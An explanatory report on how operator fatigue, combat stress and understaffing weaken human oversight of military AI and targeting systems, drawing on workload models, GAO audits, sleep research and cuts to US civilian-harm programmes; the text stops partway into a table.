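# Operator fatigue, combat stress and understaffing in the human oversight of military AI

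## What do the designers of military AI assume about its operators?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sift surveillance data, recommend targets, steer drones and, in some air defences, fire at incoming threats. The usual safeguard is a human operator who runs the system, supervises it or approves its output, and who is expected to catch its mistakes. In war, that operator may be short of sleep, under fire and covering for missing crew. Designers and approving officials have to decide what to expect of the operator long before then. Anything they take for granted, such as crew size, rest, training or time to decide, is a design assumption. The value of human oversight in war depends largely on which of those assumptions still hold.

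The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) describes a fictional operator approving an attack. She flies small drones with explosive charges into armoured vehicles. Jamming often cuts the link between pilot and drone, so her newest model can finish an attack by itself. She is using it in the field for the third time, and her side is outnumbered. As she nears a group of troop carriers, the software starts to track them, but the video is patchy and dust from the vehicles may confuse the software. Another operator has just lost the connection on the final approach of a manual attack, so she switches on the autonomous mode. The interface asks her to confirm the target. A teammate tells her that the carriers are still at a distance from friendly troops, and she confirms. The video cuts out several hundred metres from the target, and after that nobody can call the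 drone back.

Her confirmation is a check on the machine only if she would have refused a bad target. For that, several things have to be true of her at once:

- She is awake, and alert enough to notice when something on the screen is off.
- She has trained on this system and knows what its software gets wrong. The drone in the example cannot tell friend from foe, because both sides use similar equipment and its processing power is limited. An operator who did not know this might take steady tracking as reassurance.
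- She can see evidence that does not come from the machine she is checking. Here it comes from a second aircraft, high above, whose video her teammate is following.
- She has time to weigh that evidence before the moment passes.
- She is free to refuse. If she expects punishment for every target she lets go, the option to reject exists only on the screen.

An operator who lacks any one of these can still press the button, and the log entry will look the same. Bode (2025) warns in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that a person placed at the end of an automated process risks being "ornamental", present but without effect on the decision.

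### The basic terms

A decision support system is software that informs a decision but formally leaves it to a person. Some systems only collect and display information, while others analyse data to predict what will happen or to recommend targets or actions. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, argues that such tools leave commanders and their staffs with less information to assemble and more to interpret and judge. If so, the state of the people making those judgements matters more than it did before.

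An autonomous weapon, by the most common definition, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This wording comes from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes. A human in the loop must approve each use of force. When the human is on the loop, the system can act by itself, and the human supervises and can stop it, though Bode notes that with air defences there are sometimes only seconds to do so.

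These labels are hard to apply to the agency's drone. The operator is in the loop until she confirms, but after the link fails she is not even on it. Whether the drone counts as an autonomous weapon depends on whether the software, if it loses the vehicle she chose, looks for the same one or picks another. The agency raises this as a matter for training, but the operator needs the answer to know what she is approving.

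Fatigue is a reduced capacity to perform, caused by sleep loss, working during the body's nightly low point, or spending a long time on a task. Combat stress is the physical and mental reaction to danger and to responsibility for killing, and it can be brief or build up over months. Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person, relative to what that person can handle. Specialists still disagree about workload. Mitchell (2000), in *Mental Workload and ARL Workload Modeling Tools*, counted more than 400 reports on it since 1979 and found no single accepted definition or theory among them.

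Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. An operator can be complacent for weeks without harm if the machine is right throughout, whereas automation bias occurs when the operator responds to a particular recommendation. Both can occur in operators who aren't tired, though experimenters have asked whether fatigue makes them worse.

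### Where the assumptions are written down

In the United States, planning for the people in a weapon system is called human systems integration. The Department of War's *Human Systems Integration* takes its definition from DoD Instruction 5000.95, which covers seven areas: how many people a system needs (manpower), what abilities they must have (personnel), what training they get, how well the equipment suits them (human factors engineering), whether the work endangers their safety or health, how well they are protected against attack, and their living and working conditions (habitability). Planners trade these against one another. For example, a clearer display may shorten the training course, and a smaller crew may call for more automation.

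The assumptions about operators appear in the documents this process produces. A task analysis lists the steps of the job and who does each. A manpower estimate works out how many people those steps require. SEBoK's *Human Systems Integration*, an entry in a reference work for systems engineers, lists its inputs as the job tasks, the rates of operation and maintenance, the associated workload, and the operational conditions. A unit's authorised strength, the number of people it is supposed to have, comes from such estimates and may be well above the number present and fit for duty. A training plan sets out what those people will know. The concept of use describes where, when and against whom they will operate the system, and an acceptance test establishes whether they can do so.

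A contract can specify even the softer conditions for a real check. The Aerospace Corporation's *Human Factors Engineering*, which gives guidance for space programmes, calls for written requirements on the number and skill of operators and on adequate time for them to review information and decide. It also calls for measuring workload and human error rates. A separate standard, MIL-STD-1472, covers equipment. The Department of Defense (2019) gives its purpose as designing with "full consideration of inherent human capabilities and limitations", and a newer edition followed in 2020. A design standard can govern what the operator sees and touches, but not how long she has been awake at the start of a shift, which depends on a duty roster that her unit draws up years later with whoever is available.

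### How a workload estimate is made

Workload estimates reach decision-makers as numbers and graphs. The US Army Research Laboratory's tool for making them is the Improved Performance Research Integration Tool (IMPRINT), which analysts can use before a prototype exists.

In the procedure Mitchell describes, the analyst divides one mission into tasks, puts them in order, estimates how long each takes and assigns each to a crew member. Durations can vary at random from run to run, because people vary in how long they take. In the simpler version of the tool, the analyst then rates each task's visual, auditory, cognitive and psychomotor (roughly, hand-movement) demands on separate scales from 0 to 7, with a description at each value. On the cognitive scale, judging a single aspect of something scores 4.6 and judging several aspects scores 6.8. When tasks overlap, the software adds up their ratings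 within each scale. In Mitchell's example, two tasks with visual ratings of 4.1 and 3.2 give the operator a visual load of 7.3 while they overlap. If the workload graph shows a peak, the designer can automate something, simplify a task, or move it to a crew member with less to do.

In target approval, for example, an operator who weighs several aspects of a proposed target (6.8) while decoding a message (5.3) carries a cognitive load of 12.1. That total is the same in the first and last hours of her shift, because the ratings describe the tasks and not the operator. In the simpler version, the total also has no effect on how well the simulated operator performs. The more advanced version adds penalties when tasks compete with each other, and the analyst can set a threshold above which the simulated operator is overloaded and changes how she works. One of the default strategies in the program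 from which this version descends is to hand a task to a less busy, qualified colleague, which assumes that such a colleague exists.

The ratings are expert judgement. Cassenti, Kelley and Carlson, in *Modeling the workload-performance relationship*, trace IMPRINT's workload algorithm to experts' ratings of tasks, and they ran four studies to support it with performance data. Hunn and Heuckeroth (2006), in *A Shadow Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Improved Performance Research Integration Tool (IMPRINT)*, are unusually frank about how they filled in a model of the US Army's Shadow drone. They gave questionnaires to 16 people, 14 of them soldiers just back from Iraq, asking how long each of 107 procedures in the operator's manual took and how many people it needed. The soldiers didn't have time to rate each task's workload as well, so the lead author rated it. For rare failures such as engine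 fires, the model used placeholder probabilities.

The simulated mission lasted about 2.4 hours with a crew of six. Workload peaked at take-off and landing, which is plausible, and the total for the person flying the aircraft came close to 80 on landing. Hunn and Heuckeroth set the threshold for high workload at 90, which they call "strictly arbitrary", and they collected no performance data that could have justified a different one. They left fatigue, time of day and changes in crew size to later versions. A model like this is a reasonable way to find the busy moments in a mission, but it gives no grounds for saying that a given crew will get through them without error, let alone a depleted one.

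### Three ways an assumption fails

Bode finds a mistaken assumption in British and American military thinking about human-machine teams, which assigns people and machines the tasks each does best as if their strengths were fixed. She follows critics who argue that handing a task to a machine creates new weaknesses in the person left watching it. It is well documented, for example, that people are poor at staying vigilant. If the critics are right, even rested and fully trained operators will let errors through because of how the work is divided.

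Other assumptions are right until conditions change. The European Defence Agency points out that the drone's software will change with new versions, so an operator who learned how it behaves last year may be wrong about it now. War also changes the crew. Hepworth and colleagues mention that a team leader may die, a subordinate may be cut off from the team, and commanders may assign more and more robots to one soldier. Crew shortages can also begin before a war. Bode notes that many militaries, including Japan's and Britain's, struggle to recruit and keep people and see AI as a possible remedy. A military that buys a system because it lacks people is unlikely to always have a full crew for it.

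It is not always clear whether an assumption was wrong from the start or became outdated. Early modellers of the Shadow assumed that it needed 18 soldiers. The fielded system required 22, and instructors at the Army's drone school told Hunn and Heuckeroth that it could use 28 or more, given the work it was doing by then. Hunn and Heuckeroth call this account anecdotal, though other staff at the school confirmed it months later. Eighteen may always have been too few, or it may have been right for a simpler system, before supervisors kept adding functions.

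Some assumptions go unstated. The European Defence Agency's long list of risks in the drone case includes stress, cognitive workload, misplaced trust and gaps in training, but omits lack of sleep, fatigue and a missing teammate. Yet the teammate tells the operator how far the target is from friendly troops and, after the video fails, reports that the vehicle has stopped. Without the teammate, the operator loses her only independent evidence. The agency also lists needing fewer people in the field as a benefit of the technology. A planner could therefore cut the teammate without contradicting anything in the annex's list of risks.

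### What a fresh crew cannot reveal

Testing can catch an assumption about operators that was wrong from the start. For example, testers can give a good crew a mix of right and wrong target proposals and count how many wrong ones it approves. Testing is much worse at catching assumptions that hold on the day of the test and fail later.

Suppose a rested, complete crew approves a fraction *r* of the wrong proposals. In war, a share *s* of the wrong proposals goes to crews who are tired or short-handed, and those crews approve a fraction *t*. The overall rate of wrong approvals is then

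(1 − *s*) × *r* + *s* × *t*.

In a test with fresh, fully staffed crews, *s* is zero, so *t* drops out of the sum. The result would be the same whether *t* was equal to *r* or ten times as high. Repeating the test a thousand times would give a more precise estimate of *r* but no information about *t*.

The rules let whoever writes the test scenario decide whether the crew is fresh or tired. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.88, Engineering* (2020) calls for validation with users "under defined operational conditions and expected mission threads". If none of the defined conditions has a third of the crew absent, the system can pass without being tested with a crew that small.

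Researchers have tried to measure how fatigue and understaffing affect drone crews. For a 1998 study, *Crew Simulations for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Applications*, four two-person crews each flew three simulated missions of 8 to 10 hours. Their performance did not decline over a mission or from day to day, although there were signs of trouble at night. This is some reassurance about long shifts, but a study of eight people flying three missions each cannot rule out a modest decline, and it provides very little evidence about how operators would perform in the third month of a war. In *Estimating the Effects of Crew Number and Crew Fatigue on the Control*, Walters and French (2005) used software to simulate tactical drone crews of different sizes and levels of fatigue over more than 400 missions. With fewer operators than recommended and more fatigue, mishaps rose by 33 per cent and the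 number of targets detected fell by 11 per cent. Because the operators were simulated, these figures are only as good as the modellers' account of what fatigue does to people. The study does show that the effects of fatigue and understaffing can be investigated before a system enters service.

Repeated testing after that point would also help. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that units using AI decision support go through regular certification and that commanders set the time, place and context in which their people may use it. Regular certification should catch training that has gone stale, but it won't detect exhaustion if the unit knows the date and sends its best-rested people. Testers can study fatigue and understaffing by keeping a crew awake for two nights and leaving a seat empty. They have no acceptable way to put the crew in mortal danger or make it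 responsible for real deaths, so they have to infer how combat stress affects an operator's approvals from partial substitutes and from actual war.

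## How far do real rest, hours and staffing fall short of the plan?

The harm that tired and short-handed crews do in war depends partly on how common they are. A military that was fully rested and staffed when a war began might keep such crews rare for a while. The United States would not start out rested and fully staffed, because even in peacetime most of its service members sleep less than its guidance recommends, and its warships sail with fewer people than its own workload studies show they need.

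Most public figures on military rest, hours and staffing come from the United States, where Congress orders audits of the armed forces and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) carries them out and publishes many of the results. Bode's examples of Japan and Britain suggest that other countries have staff shortages too, but comparable public data on their crews' sleep and hours are scarce. The American figures don't cover people supervising AI. The closest groups they cover are drone pilots and the naval officers in charge of a ship's combat systems.

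GAO's *Military Readiness* (2024) covers sleep in all the services. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2021) covers rest and crewing on surface ships. Its follow-up, *Navy Readiness* (2023), adds later figures from the Navy.

| | Planned | Measured | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep, all services | At least 7 hours a night | About a third report 7 or 8 hours; most report 6 or fewer | Department-wide surveys, 2005 to 2018 (GAO, 2024) |
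| Sleep, ships' watch officers | At least 7 hours a day | 14% got 7 or more; 67% got 5 or fewer | Survey of 143 officers, 2020 (GAO, 2021) |
| Workday, ships' watch officers | At most 12 hours | 88% had no such limit in practice | Same survey |
| Sleep, surface fleet | 7.5 hours available | 6.26 hours available, 5.25 slept | Navy safety surveys, reported in 2023 (GAO, 2023) |
| Enlisted crew, surface ships | 100% of required posts | 85% filled | Crew records, September 2020 (GAO, 2021) |

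### Sleep

A Department of Defense instruction tells the services to build at least seven hours of sleep into duty schedules and battle plans, but only "as mission requirements permit". A commander can therefore keep a crew awake for an urgent operation without violating it. Some jobs have firmer limits. Army air traffic controllers normally work eight-hour shifts and a 40-hour week, which may rise to 50 hours for no more than 60 days. Like people supervising an automated weapon, they watch a screen for dangers that seldom appear.

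Even a firm rule on sleep before flights can shift the lost sleep to other nights, where an audit of pre-flight rest would miss it. A Marine fighter pilot told GAO that the sleep rules apply only to the night before a flight. Other duties pile up on the remaining days, and the pilot called the result "planned periods of sleep deprivation".

That comment comes from a survey that GAO sent to 1,720 people in jobs prone to fatigue, including drone pilots, nuclear missile crews and aircraft mechanics. Only 245 gave usable replies. So few enlisted people answered that GAO summarised the results only for the 190 officers. Of these officers, 26 per cent slept less than six hours a night and another 67 per cent slept six to seven. Half rated their sleep as poor. GAO is right not to extend these results to anyone else, because badly rested people may have been more likely than others to reply, or less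 likely because they were too busy.

Broader official surveys also found that many personnel sleep too little. In the Army's annual survey, between 34 and 39 per cent of soldiers over five years reported sleeping seven or more hours on work nights. All of these surveys rely on self-reported sleep. The Navy has also fitted some crews with rings and watches that record sleep, and according to GAO, those readings also showed less sleep than is healthy.

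Figures from combat zones are rarer and older. When an Army and Marine Corps team surveyed deployed soldiers in 2012, 27 per cent reported high or very high concern about not getting enough sleep. About 6 per cent said sleepiness had led them to make a mistake or have an accident. The true share may well have been higher, since a drowsy soldier won't notice every mistake.

### Hours and crews at sea

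GAO's 2020 survey of naval officers is stronger evidence than its later one on sleep, because GAO designed the sample to represent the whole group. It received 351 valid replies, a response rate of 41 per cent, and used the 143 from officers who had been at sea within the past year and had stood watch in charge of navigation, combat systems or engines. The margin of error is up to 10 percentage points, which is small compared with the gap between 14 and 100 per cent.

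Most of these officers had a watch schedule built around the body's daily rhythm. The most common one, three hours on watch and nine off, should leave room for seven hours of unbroken sleep, but other duties took up too much of that time. In the Navy's survey that year, sailors named workload, required meetings and drills as the main things that kept them from sleeping. A planner who looked only at the watch schedule would conclude that the crew had enough rest. The attendance record would look fine too, since 94 per cent of the officers said they had never missed a watch. But they often turned up tired, and 65 per cent said they sometimes or often had trouble staying alert and focused.

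In the later figures, sailors' schedules left them about an hour and a quarter short of the 7.5 hours they should have had available for sleep, and they slept an hour less than their schedules allowed. Sailors named workload as the leading cause of poor sleep, followed by uncomfortable mattresses. Navy officials told GAO that they could not find an office willing to pay for better mattresses across the fleet, though they had won approval to replace mattresses every three years instead of every five.

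Long hours start with how the Navy sets crew sizes. Roughly speaking, it divides the work on a ship by the hours it expects of each sailor, so a longer expected week produces a smaller crew. Navy Times (2017) reports that the Navy raised the standard week from 67 to 70 hours during a period of deliberately small crews, and kept it at 70 after it began to restore posts. For the same amount of work, that change cuts the calculated crew by about 4 per cent, for example from 300 sailors to 287.

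A Navy study in 2014 found that sailors were on duty for 108 hours a week, against 81 in the plan. Productive work took up 90 of those hours, against a planned 70, and the other 18 went to training and administrative duties, according to an interview that GAO published. That left about eight and a half hours a day off duty, so a sailor who slept for seven had an hour and a half to eat, wash and do everything else. GAO's *Right-Sizing Navy Ship Crews* (2017) notes that the extra hours have to come out of rest or other free time.

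According to *SecNav Questions Reports of 100-Hour Work Weeks for Sailors* (2017), then Navy Secretary Richard Spencer did not accept the study because sailors had reported their own hours and, as far as he knew, had counted meals as work. Self-reporting is a weakness, but meals cannot explain the gap. An hour and a half of meals a day comes to 10.5 hours a week, and sailors reported working 27 hours more than planned. The Navy's 2020 survey, with more than 10,000 replies, also suggests long weeks. Respondents slept 5.4 hours a day on average and spent 69 per cent of their waking time on work and individual training, or about 90 hours a week. That is well below the study's 108 hours but above the planned 81. These sailors also reported their own hours, and they were not a representative sample.

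Using monthly crew records for 140 ships, GAO found that the average shortfall in enlisted sailors grew from 8 per cent of required posts in October 2016 to 15 per cent in September 2020. Until 2021 the Navy tracked its crews against funded posts, which were fewer than the posts its workload studies required. By that count, ships were only about 7 per cent short in September 2020.

GAO's data imply that the average enlisted crew fell from about 515 to 500 while the average requirement rose from 557 to 588, so about two-thirds of the growth in the staffing gap came from the higher requirement. Some of that increase may reflect a changing mix of ships, but the Navy had also redone its workload studies and found that several classes needed more people, including 32 more on each destroyer of its main type. If the extra work had existed all along, crews in 2016 were already more understaffed than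 the official figures showed.

Staffing also varies widely around the fleet average. Dock landing ships, which carry landing craft, had all the enlisted sailors they needed in 33 of the 48 months. The large Nimitz-class aircraft carriers never had more than 90 per cent of the sailors they needed, and at worst each was short by about 565. Officials told GAO that, within a ship, the engine and combat systems departments have greater shortages of qualified sailors than the others. The combat systems shortage matters more for automated weapons than the fleet average does, because those sailors work with the ship's sensors and missiles.

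A fully staffed department may still lack the right people, so the Navy tracks both "fill", the share of posts with somebody in them, and "fit", the share with somebody who has the right skills. GAO later examined both measures for 2018 to 2023. Even fit can overstate how qualified a crew is, because the Navy's method counts some junior sailors as filling posts that call for senior ones.

More recent reports show little sign of recovery. In 2024 GAO surveyed the second-in-command on 232 ships and submarines, and 63 per cent of those consulted found it moderately to extremely difficult to complete repairs at sea with the sailors they had, according to The Maritime Executive. The Navy was then short of about 25,000 enlisted people, or 10 per cent. In December 2025 GAO still listed understaffing among the Navy's safety problems (Briseño, 2025, *GAO Says Navy Understaffing, Lax Penalties Increase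 Fire Risks*).

### The USS Fitzgerald collision

In June 2017 the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a merchant ship off Japan, and seven sailors died. Two months later another destroyer, the USS John S. McCain, hit an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten died. The Navy found that fatigue was a cause of both collisions, and the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal accident investigator, called it a contributing cause. The people on watch on both bridges had slept little or not at all the night before, which made them less aware of what was happening and less able to react. According to GAO, the board also found that the Navy had no programme to make sure crews got enough sleep. The Navy had recommended better watch schedules in 2013 but had done little else about fatigue on its ships.

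Lack of training was a problem as well as tiredness. Both destroyers were based at Yokosuka in Japan. *Navy Readiness*, Pendleton's (2017) testimony to the Senate, reports that the Navy's schedule for cruisers and destroyers based in the United States set aside 26 per cent of their time for training. The schedule for those based in Japan set aside none, so crews trained when they could. In January 2015, 7 per cent of the Japan-based crews' certifications for warfare tasks had expired. By June 2017 the share had risen to 37 per cent, and most of the expired certifications, which included seamanship and air warfare, were at least five months out of date.

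So the assumptions about rest and training had failed on the same group of ships. The Navy had also cut its crews in the early 2000s and had since reversed only some of those cuts. Nobody can say how many of the 17 deaths rest alone would have prevented. The investigators looked at these two nights because they ended in disaster, and plenty of equally tired crews reached port safely. The collisions are good evidence that fatigue can contribute to a fatal error by a trained watch team, but we can learn little from them about how often it does.

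### Why training and leave go first

Commanders short of people tend to give up training first, because covering the posts takes up more of each person's week. In a hypothetical targeting cell, ten posts staffed day and night need 168 hours of work each per week, or 1,680 in total, which 42 people can supply at 40 hours each. If only 35 people are present, each works 48 hours, and if only 28 are present, each works 60, or five 12-hour shifts.

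The cell has lost a third of its people, and those who remain work 50% more hours. Each further loss adds more hours per person than the one before. Going from 42 people to 41 adds about one hour to everyone's week, but going from 28 to 27 adds more than two.

The calculation so far assumes that nobody is ever ill, on leave or on a course. If one person in seven is away at any time, the full cell has 36 people to fill the posts, at 47 hours a week each, and the depleted cell has 24, at 70 hours each. The commander can't shorten the week, and closing a post leaves a gap in the cell's cover. But she can cancel leave and courses, which immediately brings the 70 hours back down to 60.

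This causes problems later. Suppose an update changes how the cell's software ranks targets, and four of her 28 people miss the course on it. If she keeps them off the posts until they have learned it, 24 people must cover the work, the week is back to 70 hours, and someone has to find time to teach the other four. If she puts them on shift anyway, every post is filled, but some operators no longer know what mistakes the software makes.

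When a Navy ship comes home, its sailors are due leave and refresher training, which leaves fewer of them aboard for the work that has built up. GAO found that the Navy had not considered this in-port work when it set crew sizes.

Drone units have had similar problems. In 2014 GAO found that the US Air Force was staffing its drone units below the crew ratio it considered best, and that heavy demands on the pilots limited their time for training. That finding is too old to show how well the units are staffed today. More recently, in GAO's sleep survey, an Army drone pilot said that the job's extra duties leave people "generally sleep deprived always". A Marine helicopter pilot said that squadrons have too few people for all the programmes they must run, so trained pilots fill other jobs and lose time for flying and study. These are individual complaints from a survey with few replies, but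 they are consistent with the arithmetic.

### Testers and strike reviewers

Operators' mistakes do more damage if nobody looks for them, and the United States has lost some of the people whose job was to look. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office, which oversees trials of new weapons under realistic conditions, to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size. The cut does not prove that any particular test got worse. But a trial with a sleepless, understaffed crew takes more planning than one with a fresh crew, and a smaller office has less capacity to insist on it.

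The record is fuller for the staff who work to prevent and investigate civilian casualties. In August 2022 the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) published a plan with 133 actions under 11 objectives, due by the end of September 2025. Several of the actions addressed errors that an overloaded operator might miss. The plan called for training against cognitive bias, better information on civilians near targets, and "red teams", independent groups that challenge targeting decisions to catch mistaken identity. The Army was building a database to hold reports of civilian harm in a standard form.

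The department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, reviewed this work between October 2024 and September 2025. DoD OIG (2026) found that by February 2025 the department had "mostly completed" seven of the objectives and partly completed four, although an appendix to the same review puts the numbers at six and five. "Mostly completed" is a generous label, since it required only that more than half of an objective's actions be complete or mostly complete. The programme was also late before it was cut. Officials from 14 parts of the department said they had struggled to hire and train qualified people, and the steering committee did not settle who was responsible for each action until December 2024.

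Parts of the department then began to cut this work back. In February 2025 the department's acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army each proposed closing or sharply reducing the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trained and advised commands on this work. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but many offices had acted as if he had approved the cuts. One regional or functional command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025. The Army stopped funding the red-team instructors and the database, which was due to enter use in October 2025. The centre lost "large numbers of personnel and leaders", and many specialists elsewhere left or moved to other jobs. None of the 11 objectives was fully complete at the end of September 2025.

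DoD OIG concluded that the department may be failing to follow its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. Staff officers and commands told the reviewers that the cuts would raise the risk of civilian casualties and failed strikes. They added that misidentified targets create extra work, because staff have to leave their usual duties to deal with the consequences. The review did not measure errors before and after the cuts, so these are informed expectations.

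The department disputes the conclusion. Its Under Secretary for Policy replied that it was complying with the law because it had appointed the senior official the law requires and the centre was still operating with full-time staff. He refused to draw up the compliance plan the inspector general had recommended, and said that the centre and the policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities. A review of the policy was due by the end of 2026. The inspector general answered that appointing an official is not enough, because the law also requires that official to oversee compliance. The Joint Staff, the senior military staff at the Pentagon, also objected to several findings but, according to the inspector general, sent no further evidence. The review was itself limited, because officials did not let the reviewers observe a steering committee meeting or use the tool that tracked progress.

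The department has been more conciliatory in public. A spokesperson told Stars and Stripes (2026) that final decisions were pending and that the department remained committed to minimising civilian harm and meeting its legal obligations. Army Times (2026) reports that lawmakers told the Army's leaders the cutbacks were illegal at a House hearing two days after the date of the review. That May, Wes Bryant, who led the centre's assessments of civilian harm until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that what remains is "a shell on paper". Bryant has a stake in the programme, but the inspector general's findings on staff and money support much of what he says.

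Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that some of the staff may be restored, and that US forces have killed hundreds of civilians since the cuts. This does not establish that the cuts caused the deaths, since the number also depends on how many strikes the forces carried out and where. Having fewer people to investigate strikes also makes it harder to determine whether the cuts played a part.

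The centre had meanwhile built a prototype AI assistant that helps military staff analyse data on civilians during operations. According to a report described by The Intercept (2026) in July, the tool cut the time to produce civilian assessments by 97 per cent in an Army exercise, which would reduce a ten-hour job to 18 minutes. A depleted staff would have good reason to want such a tool, and several more Army units have asked for it. However, the figure measures only speed, and somebody who knows the area still needs time to check whether the assessment is right.

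## What do fatigue and combat stress do to decisions about targets?

Tired, understaffed crews can often keep a ship or a drone running for days, because they can still do much of their work well when tired. Fatigue first impairs abilities that are harder for others to observe. For example, an operator who has been awake for two nights may aim as steadily as ever but fail to notice that the vehicle in her sights is not the one she was told to look for.

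### How sleep loss affects attention

Pressure to sleep builds for as long as a person stays awake, and the body clock adds a low point before dawn, roughly between 3 and 6 a.m. Together they can make performance fall in steps. *Effects of Continuous Operations (CONOPS) on Soldier and Unit Performance* (Belenky, Krueger and colleagues, 1987), a review for the US Army, describes a Canadian experiment in which people did the work of a brigade headquarters for 54 continuous hours. Their performance stayed near its normal level for 18 hours, dropped to 70 per cent of that level over the next six, held steady for 18 more, and then fell to 40 per cent. Both drops came during the pre-dawn low. An operator might therefore appear to be coping at midnight on her second night without sleep, a few hours before her performance drops sharply again.

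Within those averages, attention fails in lapses, or microsleeps, of one to ten seconds, during which the person stops responding altogether. Lapses become more frequent the longer a person stays awake. Between them, tired people can still do simple jobs adequately, though they find it harder to concentrate. *Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Performance during a Change Signal Task* (Honn, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes tired performance as unstable as well as slow. If so, most of a tired operator's checks may be sound, and a supervisor who looks at only a few may see nothing wrong.

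Long, dull tasks such as radar watches are the most likely to produce lapses. Practice, interest, rest breaks and prompt feedback all give some protection. Someone supervising an automated air defence system has little of it, because hours can pass without an event and she may never learn that she missed one.

The effect of fatigue also depends on who sets the pace of work. In a 72-hour experiment at the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research, output on mental tests, measured as correct answers per unit of time, fell by about 25 per cent for every 24 hours awake. Much of that fall was loss of speed. Tired people who can do arithmetic at their own pace tend to stay accurate by slowing down, but their performance drops quickly when somebody else sets the pace. Suppose an operator needs 30 seconds to judge a proposed target, and a new one arrives every 35 seconds. If her output falls by a quarter,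 each judgement takes 40 seconds, and she has to fall behind or look less closely.

### One lost night and weeks of short sleep

The sailors and soldiers in the American surveys were sleeping five or six hours a night for months, and few were going whole nights without sleep. The closest military experiments allowed even less sleep. In a British Army trial, three platoons of paratroopers dug in, patrolled and withdrew for up to nine days while experienced officers judged them. The platoon that got no sleep was ineffective after three nights, and the one that got an hour and a half a night was ineffective after six days. The platoon that got three hours a night was still effective at the end. It did better than the platoon that got an hour and a half, even though that platoon had a much better leader, a sergeant with long combat experience.

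Based on such studies, the 1987 review put the minimum at about four to four and a half hours of sleep a night. Performance deteriorates quickly when people sleep less than that, but those who sleep more can carry on for weeks while their sleep debt grows. That minimum now looks too low, because later research has linked several nights of restricted sleep to impairments comparable to those from total sleep loss.

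People who are short of sleep are also poor judges of their own condition. In one experiment, volunteers had their sleep restricted for seven nights. Their ratings of their own sleepiness levelled off after the fourth day, but tests showed that they fell asleep faster every day. An operator in her second week of short nights may honestly report that she has got used to them, even if she hasn't.

Practised skill can also hide the problem from others. In two US Army studies, 12 helicopter pilots flew for 11 to 14 hours a day, one group in the air and the other in a simulator, on about four hours' sleep a night. They completed every mission over five days, but by the fourth day they sometimes forgot safety checks or missed familiar turns, and some of the simulator copilots fell asleep.

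Broken sleep can be nearly as bad as none. In *The Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Performance During Continuous Combat Operations*, Belenky, Penetar and colleagues describe an experiment in which a tone sounded every two or three minutes through the night. The tone destroyed the restorative value of sleep even for people who never woke fully. Belenky and colleagues suspect this is why commanders who napped in noisy operations centres told them they felt no better afterwards. Longer naps seem to work, since British researchers found four separate one-hour naps as restorative as four hours of unbroken sleep.

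The same chapter describes 14-day exercises in the California desert, where squads and crews slept seven to eight hours a night but staff at battalion and brigade headquarters slept little more than four. The junior soldiers improved over the two weeks, while their seniors were barely functioning by the end. If wars follow the same pattern, the officers who approve strikes may be among the most tired people involved.

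Recovery from sleep loss is quick at first and then slows. British soldiers who had been awake for 90 hours went from 35 to 60 per cent of their normal mental performance after one four-hour sleep, and reached 80 per cent after the third. Schlitter, Beauchamps and colleagues (2026), in *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation*, also found that a short sleep repairs only part of the damage to decisions. An operator who has gone without sleep for days is therefore unlikely to be fully recovered after four hours in bed.

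### Fear and burnout

Fear keeps people awake, but psychologists have long argued that high arousal also narrows attention to whatever seems most threatening. An operator under fire may see a rocket launcher clearly and miss the family beside it.

In the field, stress and sleep loss usually come together. In a 2002 study, Harris Lieberman's team at the US Army Research Institute of Environmental Medicine tested 68 Navy SEAL trainees during their hardest week of training. After about three days of heavy exertion, cold and almost no sleep, the trainees did worse on tests of vigilance, reaction time, learning and memory. Caffeine improved their vigilance and reaction time but not their marksmanship. Because all the trainees faced every hardship at once, the results don't show how much of the decline came from lost sleep. The trainees were also under pressure from instructors, which differs from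 the stress of facing an enemy.

The laboratory study *Total sleep deprivation reduces top-down regulation of emotion* suggests one way fatigue could make stress worse. Sleep-deprived volunteers processed emotional material normally but were less able to control negative feelings when asked to. A tired operator may feel no more fear than a rested one but find it harder to set aside.

Burnout builds up over months and combines emotional exhaustion, detachment from the work and a declining sense of doing it well. The World Health Organization classifies it as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition. US Air Force psychologists have repeatedly found burnout in surveys of drone crews, who tended to blame long hours, shift work and understaffing more than the killing itself. These surveys measure how crews feel, not how often they wrongly approve targets, so the claim that burned-out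 crews misjudge more targets is an inference, though a reasonable one.

### Aiming, sorting and changing one's mind

In 2009, University of Texas psychologists studied how sleep loss affects fast categorisation, which means sorting things by a quick overall impression. They tested 49 West Point cadets twice, a day apart, and kept 21 of them awake in between. According to UT News' *Sleep Deprivation Negatively Affects Split-Second Decision Making, Study Shows*, the rested cadets' accuracy rose from 74 to 78.3 per cent, while the sleepless cadets' accuracy fell from 73.1 to 70.7 per cent. Most of the resulting gap came from the rested group's improvement, so the experiment is better evidence that sleepless people fail to improve than that they get worse. Accuracy fell much more among sleepless cadets who switched from relying on impressions to trying to apply explicit rules. The researchers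 compared the task to telling an enemy from a civilian, but the cadets did not make that decision in the experiment.

*The effect of sleep restriction on cognitive performance in elite cognitive performers*, a systematic review, includes a 2019 study by Smith and colleagues in which 15 serving soldiers did a task that required them to shoot foes and spare friends. After one night with only two hours available for sleep, they made more errors in a demanding version of the task. Their accuracy in hitting foes did not change significantly, even after a second such night.

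Other studies show a similar split between carrying out a task and working out what the situation requires. Harrison and Horne (2000) reviewed many of them in *The Impact of Sleep Deprivation on Decision Making*.

| Held up | Declined | Time awake | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
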